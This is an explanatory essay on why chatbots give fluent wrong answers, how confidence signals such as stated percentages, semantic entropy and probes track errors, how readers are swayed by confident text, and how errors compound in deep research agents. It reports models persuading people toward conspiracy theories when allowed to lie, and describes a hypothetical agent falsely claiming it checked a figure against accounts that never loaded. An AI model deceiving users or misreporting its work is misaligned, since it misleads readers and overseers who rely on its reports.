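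Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the university's press release, includes an example in which someone asks whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. The original model's answer is that they were and that the evidence is overwhelming, while the warm model's answer is that there are many differing opinions. The worse answer is the more cautious one, so a reader who has learned to trust hedged replies would be misled.

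The experiment shows that a style chosen to make a product pleasant can also make it less accurate, and a user who sees only the warm version can't compare it with another. Because the experiment compares different versions of a model, it doesn't show that the warmest replies from any one chatbot are the most likely to be wrong.

### A stated percentage

A user can ask a model how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The model writes this number as it writes any other text, and "90%" may not match the probabilities the software used to pick the answer.

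Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study of people and four chatbots. Both groups predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia, football forecasts and a drawing game like Pictionary, and afterwards estimated how well they had done. Both started out overconfident, but only the people adjusted their estimates after doing the task. Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised 0.93 on average, and then estimated that it had recognised 14.4.

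The researchers collected their data over two years, so the models are now old. The retrospective estimates are also of a total score, and a model can misjudge its total while still giving higher confidence to the answers it gets right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a much newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model selected 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and assigned each a probability. It was highly overconfident, but more often than not it gave higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve.

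Some models do well on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

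Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Most of the percentages it stated were either near 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions.

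The Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and discrimination, but a short calculation partly separates them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its percentages did distinguish some right answers from wrong ones. Part of the advantage may come from recognising kinds of question, since models tended to state 25% for the unknowable ones, which a reader could have identified without help.

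Models with the same stated confidence can differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on reading values from images of charts. Average stated confidence was about 98% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.3%. Claude Fable 5 also got 97.1% right, with an average stated confidence of only 89%. Sánchez also gave models folders of financial documents in which irrelevant files surrounded the evidence. Accuracy on this task ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%, and Sánchez concludes that the models' stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong.

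On a misleading task, models can even state higher confidence when they are wrong than when they are right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, who was 17, 28 or 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer and the oldest had written about hockey tickets, so style was a misleading clue to age. Lee then calculated the correlation between confidence and correctness, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the two have no linear relationship.

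| Model | Average confidence | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68% | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | −0.14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 85% | −0.27 |

Only Fable 5 had a positive correlation between stated confidence and accuracy that chance would not easily explain, and it was weak. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong. Comparing stated confidence across models would not have shown which were more accurate either. When the models saw the answers without any background, Fable 5 matched 94% correctly at an average confidence of 67%, and DeepSeek matched 23% correctly at 88%.

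The study used only three texts on one topic, and Lee presents it as a case study that can't give an error rate for other tasks. The three matches in each session also depend on one another, so the statistical tests of the correlations are less reliable than they would be with the same number of independent answers. The models' confidence percentages varied little, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Even so, the results undercut advice from the Carnegie Mellon study that low stated confidence is a good sign that an answer can't be trusted. On this task, checking only the low-confidence answers from three of the models would have missed the answers that most needed checking.

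Training can improve a model's confidence scores. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, describes a method that rewards both correct answers and well-calibrated confidence scores. The method reduced calibration error by up to 90% without loss of accuracy, including on tasks outside the training. As System A shows, a user can't judge from that figure alone how well the new scores pick out individual errors.

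### Agreement among repeated answers

Software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A DeepSeek model, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Kalai and colleagues' simple safeguard, asking each question twice, makes use of this variation.

Comparing answers word by word doesn't work well, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in form. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings. Their method draws several answers, typically ten, and uses a language model to judge whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. Answers that imply each other go into the same group. The method then calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups:

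semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. This version needs only the text of the answers, and it performs about as well as another version that weights the answers by the model's probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes names the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C, in various wordings, and four name G12D. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so

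semantic entropy = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.31 + 0.37 = 0.67 (after rounding)

The result would be zero if all ten answers had meant the same thing, and ln 10, or 2.30, if they had all meant different things. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of one right answer would also score 2.30. The result would still be 0.67 if six answers had named the wrong target and four the right one. A high value is therefore a reason for the user to be cautious about the question, but it doesn't show which answer to believe.

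Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into separate claims, turned each claim into questions, and checked whether new answers agreed with it. The grouping step can cause false alarms, as it did when it separated an answer that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 from others that gave 1 October 1998.

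More recent evidence also favours agreement among answers over stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared these two signals and a third from inside the model. All three had calibration errors of about 0.04, with no reliable difference between them. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy differed much more between high-scoring and low-scoring answers when the score was agreement. The comparison is rough because each signal was available for a different set of questions.

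### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement among answers can't expose an error that a model makes every time. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten sampled answers may repeat it, and their semantic entropy will then be zero, the lowest possible score. Right answers can at best tie with the repeated error, and those with some variation will look less reliable than it does. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such errors.

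In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones in four open-weight models. They classed an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse.

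Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated, but the number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. They tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, all older than today's leading systems, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, comparing repeated answers will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors as models improve.

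A second model can help catch errors because different models often repeat different ones. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B repeatedly gave that answer to only 9.6%. Agreement between two models is therefore better evidence of accuracy than one model's agreement with itself, though it isn't proof.

### Probabilities and hidden states

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers are a more direct signal of accuracy than its words. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported that the probabilities large models assigned to the option letters in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated. The result depended on the format, and both calibration and accuracy got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

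For open questions, the researchers used a measure called P(True). The model proposes an answer, the software asks it whether that answer is true, and the researchers record the probability of the token for "true". This works better when the model also sees several of its other attempts. A second measure, P(IK), for "I know", comes from an extra output that researchers train to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. After training on trivia, P(IK) still helped to distinguish which mathematics and coding questions the model could answer, but it was poorly calibrated on them.

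Many later methods use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the model has computed at a given token and layer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) sets out the simplest kind:

probability of an error = σ(w · u)

Here u is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers mark a set of answers right or wrong, then adjust w until the formula predicts the marks, leaving the language model unchanged. They can apply a probe before the model writes an answer or after it has processed one.

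Probes can do very well on the kind of question used to train them. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on models compressed to save memory reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, and at least 0.997 on another benchmark. A more complex classifier hardly improved on the simple formula. These scores exceed the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature, but the difference between the two benchmarks shows how much the result depends on the test.

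*Grounding Probes* (2026) compares reading a model's hidden state with asking the same model for a verdict. Four models read answers written by other models, along with the documents those answers should have followed. Probes on the hidden states detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, while asking the models directly scored between 0.42 and 0.73. This shows that a model's hidden state can contain information missing from its stated verdict, as Nguyen and colleagues found for unanswerable questions. Because the models had the documents, the study did not test whether errors can be detected without sources.

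Probes do worse on unfamiliar questions and on self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy fails to detect. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.96 for inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent ones. When the training and test questions came from different datasets, the range for self-consistent errors fell to 0.69 to 0.79. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised it to 0.79 to 0.88.

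Yona and colleagues take the poor transfer of probes as evidence that hidden states often lack the information needed to tell true answers from false ones. Tan and colleagues' results support a weaker conclusion, since their probes performed well above chance even on repeated errors. But a probe also needs someone to label its training answers and access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give chatbot users.

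### How the signal is lost on the way to the reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much of a model's internal confidence is conveyed to readers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o answered short trivia questions, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its answer. Participants read each question and the model's explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

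The models' own probabilities had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates, based on the ordinary explanations, had AUROCs of only 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. These models are old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, which may have made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones than in everyday use. The gap is still informative because both sets of scores come from the same questions.

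A model's explanation can omit the low probability it gave its answer. In an illustration from the study, a model gives option C a probability of 0.46, which is higher than for any other option but less than an even chance. The software selects C and asks for an explanation, and the model argues for C without indicating that its probability was only 0.46. A reader who finds the argument convincing may put the chance that C is right at 95%.

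Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with only a phrase such as "I am sure". But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (average AUROC 0.54) than with only the phrase (0.57).

Wording that matched the model's probabilities helped people judge whether its answers were correct. Steyvers and colleagues had models write unsure, somewhat sure and sure versions of each explanation, then kept only the judgments in which the version a participant saw matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates of the model's accuracy were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, since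 knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't show which answer is right.

Yona and colleagues propose training models so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means it might well give a different one. This appears technically feasible. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* rewrites answers to express a chosen confidence signal, and the confidence expressed in the rewritten text closely matches that signal, with a rank correlation above 0.9. But a model that repeats the same error every time would still state it confidently. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them.

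People can therefore sometimes tell right answers from wrong ones without sources. Someone with access to a model's probabilities, its hidden states or ten attempts at the same question can often tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Most users have only one answer in ordinary prose. They can ask again in a new conversation or try a different model, and any disagreement is a good reason to look the answer up. Answers that agree may still be wrong, because a model can make the same error every time.

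## How readers judge a fluent wrong answer

A reader who has one answer and no sources must still decide whether to believe it. People judge statements partly by how they are worded, and psychologists documented this habit long before chatbots existed.

### Ease and confidence as cues

People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. Repetition has a similar effect, because a familiar sentence takes less effort to read.

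People also tend to take a confident speaker for a competent one, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it in 2004 with two imaginary financial advisers who forecast whether shares would rise. One gave moderate probabilities and the other more extreme, overconfident ones. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

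Trusting clear, detailed writing and trusting confidence both work tolerably well among people. Someone who knows little about a subject usually struggles to write about it clearly and in detail, and a colleague who is often certain and wrong gets a reputation for it. But a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

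Confident wording seems to raise trust in chatbots. Aalborg University describes an experiment in which 24 people read chatbot answers phrased with more or less certainty. They rated the confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source of information. But some of them lost trust when an answer seemed overconfident and the chatbot couldn't support it. The group was too small to show how common that reaction is. The absence of a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is right, so readers who give much weight to a confident tone are overreacting to it.

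### Puzzles that the reader could check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do with wrong answers they could have caught by thinking. In three experiments, 1,372 people each answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind immediately. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

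The first experiment was run in a laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 worked alone and 238 could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, each with a short explanation. GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers controlled which answers it gave.

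| | Consulted the chatbot | Followed its advice when they consulted it | Answered correctly, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 45.8% |
| Chatbot right | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

Participants accepted 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 1.16 in the odds formula. That makes it about as weak a signal as the absence of a hedge. If 76% of a system's answers are right, about 79% of the answers these readers accept will be right, and so will slightly more than half of the answers they reject. Rejection is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 7.3/20.2, or 0.36, but participants rejected only a fifth of the wrong answers.

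Some participants would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, so those who matched the chatbot weren't necessarily persuaded by it. Accuracy is a fairer measure of its influence. Of the participants who consulted the chatbot and got wrong advice, at most 20.2% answered correctly, because the rest repeated the advice. People working alone got 45.8% right.

Participants do not seem to have consulted the chatbot only on questions they would have got wrong. When the chatbot was set to give right answers, participants must have got about 45% right when they did not consult it to produce the overall score of 71.0%. People without a chatbot also scored almost exactly 45%, so the questions on which participants asked for help were probably not much harder for them.

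Following advice is not foolish in itself, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the questions, and people go on treating its advice as they did here, their expected accuracy is

31.5% + p × (71.0% − 31.5%)

which exceeds 45.8% once p is above about 0.36. A chatbot that was right on 90% of such puzzles would raise average accuracy to about 67%. But participants didn't have to choose between accepting all of its advice and working alone. Checking a proposed price for the ball takes one addition, which is easier than finding the price in the first place. A reader who did that addition could have kept most of the benefit of the right answers and avoided the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call the failure to do this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

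The chatbot also made people more confident. Participants who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without it. Their accuracy was only about five percentage points higher across right and wrong advice combined. Participants who had received more wrong advice were not reliably less confident, so they seem not to have noticed how often the chatbot misled them.

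Shaw and Nave's second experiment put people under time pressure. Right advice made up for some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy. In the third experiment, participants earned money for right answers and were told after each question whether they were right. The rewards and feedback improved performance, and right advice improved it further, but wrong advice again led to more errors. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback may weaken cognitive surrender without removing it. Even this partial improvement may be hard to get in ordinary use, where nobody tells users right after they accept a chatbot's answer whether it was correct.

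### Questions on which thinking doesn't help

People who have forgotten a minor detail from a film can't work it out by reasoning. Without a source, they can guess, decline to answer, or take someone's word for it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports an experiment that used such questions to test whether AI advice changes how readily people admit that they don't know. The 3,132 participants received six questions about minor visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong.

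In Study 1a, participants who worked alone declined 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment as Study 1b, using wrong answers they had generated in advance. Participants who worked alone declined 44% of the questions in this study, and those with access to the prepared answers declined 3%.

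In Study 2, when no money was at stake, access to advice reduced correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. (The paper's abstract says confidence nearly doubled, but it was more than two and a half times as high.) Participants with access to advice declined only 1% of the questions, so they got about nine in ten wrong, compared with fewer than six in ten without advice.

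In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain money by answering only if their chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues' proposal for grading models uses the same rule when the confidence threshold is 50%. The table shows how often participants declined and how often those with access to advice were right. In Study 3, the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before each question, and in Study 4 the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

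| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 14% |

The people in Study 2 who had both advice and money at stake lost more than 6 cents per question on average, and would have done better by declining every time. Their confidence, which averaged 73.5, explains why they didn't, since answering looks like a good bet to someone who believes they have a 73.5% chance of being right. The advice could lead people to lose money just by convincing them that they knew the answer, even if they were still careful about losing money.

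Money made people somewhat more cautious. In Study 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. The stakes also raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points among people without AI and by 6 points among those with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no reliable evidence of this in any of the three studies. The advice had a much larger effect than the money, lowering the rate of declining by about 30 points in Study 3.

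Unrequested advice had much the same effect as advice that people chose to see. Search engines and office software now display AI-generated text by default, so users may read an AI's answer first without asking for it. In Study 4, the share of right answers doubled from 7% to 14% when money was at stake. Participants could no longer choose not to see the advice, so they must have disregarded it more often.

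People's reluctance to decline could have been sensible, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong. Whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person can know, and a reply about a uniform gives no sign that the model gets such details wrong. Someone whose chatbot had usually been right before would have had reason to expect another right answer. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were frequently correct on all but one of them, so the fall in accuracy doesn't carry over to better systems.

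The finding that people became less willing to decline a question is harder to dismiss. Participants who would have said "I don't know" if working alone gave an answer once the model had supplied one, and made little allowance for the chance that its answer was also a guess. A model that rarely declines to answer can therefore make its users less likely to decline, even when they don't know the answer and the model's is a guess.

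### Corrections that readers miss

A reader may also already hold the false belief and ask a question that assumes it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how models respond in such cases. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into false statements and put them to seven models in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true, while others mentioned it in passing, such as a student preparing for an exam asking for search terms related to it, or a professor asking for academic papers on it.

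When the user was looking for information, the models pushed back against the false statement in 65.3% of their replies. They often did so softly. One indirect phrase in the study is "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", where a direct reply would have called the claim false. The models mixed criticism with praise or agreement in 29.4% of the replies (60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), usually putting the agreement first. The replies averaged about 47 lines, with the criticism on two or three of them.

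To see what readers took from these replies, the researchers recruited 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese. Each person read five replies to false statements and rated each statement's accuracy from 1 to 5 before and after reading. The five replies were all of one type, which either refuted the statement explicitly, criticised it indirectly, agreed with it before criticising it indirectly, or only agreed with it. Participants believed they were judging how useful the suggested search terms were.

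Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made ratings more accurate. Even then, just 46.7% of the English speakers' final ratings and 43.8% of the German speakers' marked the false statement as inaccurate, compared with 28.7% and 28.6% after indirect criticism. Chinese speakers' ratings improved significantly only when the reply agreed first and then criticised indirectly. This difference between languages may not hold up in a larger study, because with three languages and four types of reply, equal groups would have had only 25 people each.

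The models in this experiment were not the source of the error, but the result complicates the usual advice that chatbots should sound less certain. Readers needed a plain "this is false" to notice a correction, and many missed even that. If developers softened every answer equally, readers would trust wrong answers less but also miss more correct ones. Softer wording helps only when it appears mainly in answers that are likely to be wrong, as in the explanations that Steyvers and colleagues matched to the models' own probabilities.

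*Pushback in a Haystack* also reports that several models pushed back more often, and with less flattery, when the researchers started the reply with "Wait a minute" and had the models continue from there. However, the models also began to object to some true statements.

### Whether truth gives an argument an advantage

People who read a single answer might be expected to resist false claims at least somewhat better than true ones, because good evidence is easier to find for true claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in conversations. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

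Experiments with several leading models found no consistent advantage for the truth. The models could substantially raise average belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. Finding a conversation helpful and informative was therefore no sign that its content was accurate.

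Other results were more favourable to the truth. Arguments against the conspiracy produced large changes of belief more often than arguments for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. Accurate conversations considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while misleading ones had little effect. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

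The models in this study argued for falsehoods because they were told to, unlike a model that invents a birthday. The study is still relevant because readers see only the text, which is persuasive for similar reasons in both cases. Costello and colleagues point to evidence that language models persuade people mainly by coherently presenting a lot of relevant evidence, and a model can present invented evidence the same way.

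### Is it the AI or the advice?

Most of these experiments don't compare wrong text from an AI with equally wrong text from a person. Shaw and Nave, like Marcoccia and colleagues, compared people who had a chatbot with people who had no help. Participants might have followed the same bad advice just as often if it had come from a stranger or a textbook. So although the results show that people accept a great deal of wrong advice from an AI, we can't conclude that they accept it because it comes from an AI.

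Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) describes a study from the University of Waterloo and University College London in which people rated answers from systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini as more credible than human answers with identical content. Other experiments have found no difference, or more trust in a human scientist than in a chatbot, so the effect of the source label probably depends on the topic and on which human the chatbot is compared with.

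Shaw and Nave did not vary how fluent the advice was, and neither did Marcoccia and colleagues. Processing fluency and the confidence heuristic are plausible explanations for what their participants did, but convenience would also explain much of it. Accepting an answer on the screen takes no effort, and a tired participant might do so even if the prose were clumsy. The evidence that wording itself matters comes from experiments that changed it, such as the one at Aalborg and the one by Steyvers and colleagues on the length of explanations.

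### What knowledge and care can catch

Some participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment were easier to mislead than others. Those whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test cut those odds by about three quarters. People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better on the questions with wrong advice, probably because they consulted the chatbot less. When they did consult it, there was no reliable difference in how often they followed its advice.

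Reasoning ability helps with puzzles, but readers can catch a false claim about the world only if it conflicts with something they know. A historian will reject an answer that dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1748, but may not notice one that moves the signing from 24 to 14 October 1648. Lawyers have submitted invented cases to courts despite their training, because no lawyer knows every case by name. Expertise therefore helps most with errors in the substance of a field and least with invented details such as page numbers, exact dates and references, which experts normally look up.

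Readers of every kind are better at spotting contradictions than errors. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people responded much more to inconsistencies in a model's answers than to errors. In the paper's own follow-up experiment with 604 people, some participants first watched a video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text. These participants became less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. The video gave them a reason to be alert, but a wrong answer that is consistent contains no contradiction for an alert reader to notice.

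People who catch errors also work differently from people who don't. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a GPT-4 chatbot's replies and recorded the clicks, scrolling and keystrokes of 77 people as they worked with it. Participants could catch the errors by using common sense when they ranked survival equipment by importance, by reading the article when they summarised it, and by searching the web when they planned a trip.

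People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully first, work more independently once they had checked a reply, and edit what they pasted. People who let many through skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot. These are correlations, so the careful habits may reflect ability or interest rather than cause the better results. The study's design may also have encouraged reliance, since the instructions told participants to use the chatbot and the researchers set the time limits so that people would need it.

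Some of the people who relied heavily on the chatbot doubted a false reply and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the error anyway. The article or a web search could have settled the matter.

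## How an error passes through an agent's steps into a finished report

Deep research systems often divide the work on a report among several agents. An error can enter at any step, and the reader seldom sees the material that would reveal it.

### One research task, step by step

Suppose a user asks how much a city's new tram line cost and whether it stayed within budget. The agent first plans how to break the question into smaller ones. If the plan covers the track and stations but leaves out the trams, the total will be too low even if every later step goes well, and the report won't list the questions the plan omitted.

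The agent then searches the web. It may find newspaper articles from before the line opened but miss the city's final accounts. The report's citations show which pages the agent used, but not what the search missed or which results the agent skipped.

Next the agent reads the pages, sometimes only in part. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system, MS-Agent, that cuts off each web page at 50,000 characters before summarising it. When a page is longer than that, the summary covers only part of it but looks like a summary of the whole page.

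An agent taking notes on an article may change "budget of €410 million" to "cost of €410 million". If the agent passes on only its notes, the next agent can't see the original wording. A citation may also disappear at this point, or end up beside the wrong sentence.

The agent that writes the report may then find one note giving the line's cost as €410 million and another giving its budget as the same amount, and conclude that the line came in exactly on budget. No source supports this. The report may add that the agent checked the figure against the city's accounts, although the page with the accounts failed to load. The system's log records the failed request, but the report doesn't mention it.

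Each step discards text, because a report that kept everything would be useless, but the discarded text includes the evidence of the error. In this example, a reader could still find the word "budget" by checking the article, but only if the report still cites it.

### How errors accumulate

If a task has n steps, each step has a probability p of being right, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, then

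P(no errors) = pⁿ

If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If mistakes aren't corrected along the way, about a third of the agent's reports would contain at least one error. With 50 steps, only about 36% would be free of errors.

Even if the errors aren't independent, the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is 20 × 2%, or 40%. At least 60% of reports will therefore be free of errors, as long as each step is right in 98% of runs. If the errors all fall in the same few runs, because one misreading leads to others, as many as 98% of reports could be free of errors. But the remaining reports would contain many errors that are consistent with each other, as the tram line's cost and budget were, so a reader looking for contradictions might find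 none.

Real agents do worse than 67% when some steps are much less reliable than 98%, or when an early mistake makes later steps more likely to fail. But an agent that caught and fixed half of its errors would raise the accuracy of each step to 99% and the share of error-free reports to 82%. If it fixed nine in ten, the share would be 96%. Some errors do no harm because they occur in notes that the final report never uses.

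METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a model with a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task would have a 98% chance of completing a 21-minute one. Its chance of completing twenty 21-minute stretches in a row, or seven hours of human work, would be 67%. METR's tests use software tasks, in which an agent can often run a program, see it fail and fix it, whereas a wrong date in a research report doesn't produce an error message.

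### Tracing errors to individual agents

Hirsch and colleagues examined where errors arise in three open-source deep research systems: MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q. In all three, a searcher summarises web pages or extracts passages from them, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters.

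The standard check compares each sentence of a finished report with the documents it cites. This can show that a sentence lacks support, but not which agent caused the problem. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared each agent's output with the material that agent had received, treating that material as correct. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to apply the following tests to each sentence:

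1. Find the passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. Remove any passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. Compare the sentence's own citations with those of the supporting passages. The sentence fails if it has no citations or lacks some that it needs.

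One method for tracing an error in a finished report starts with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's sentence fails a test, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. If the sentence passes, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the tests, until it finds a fault or reaches the original web page. On a sample of 50 sentences, the method gave the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

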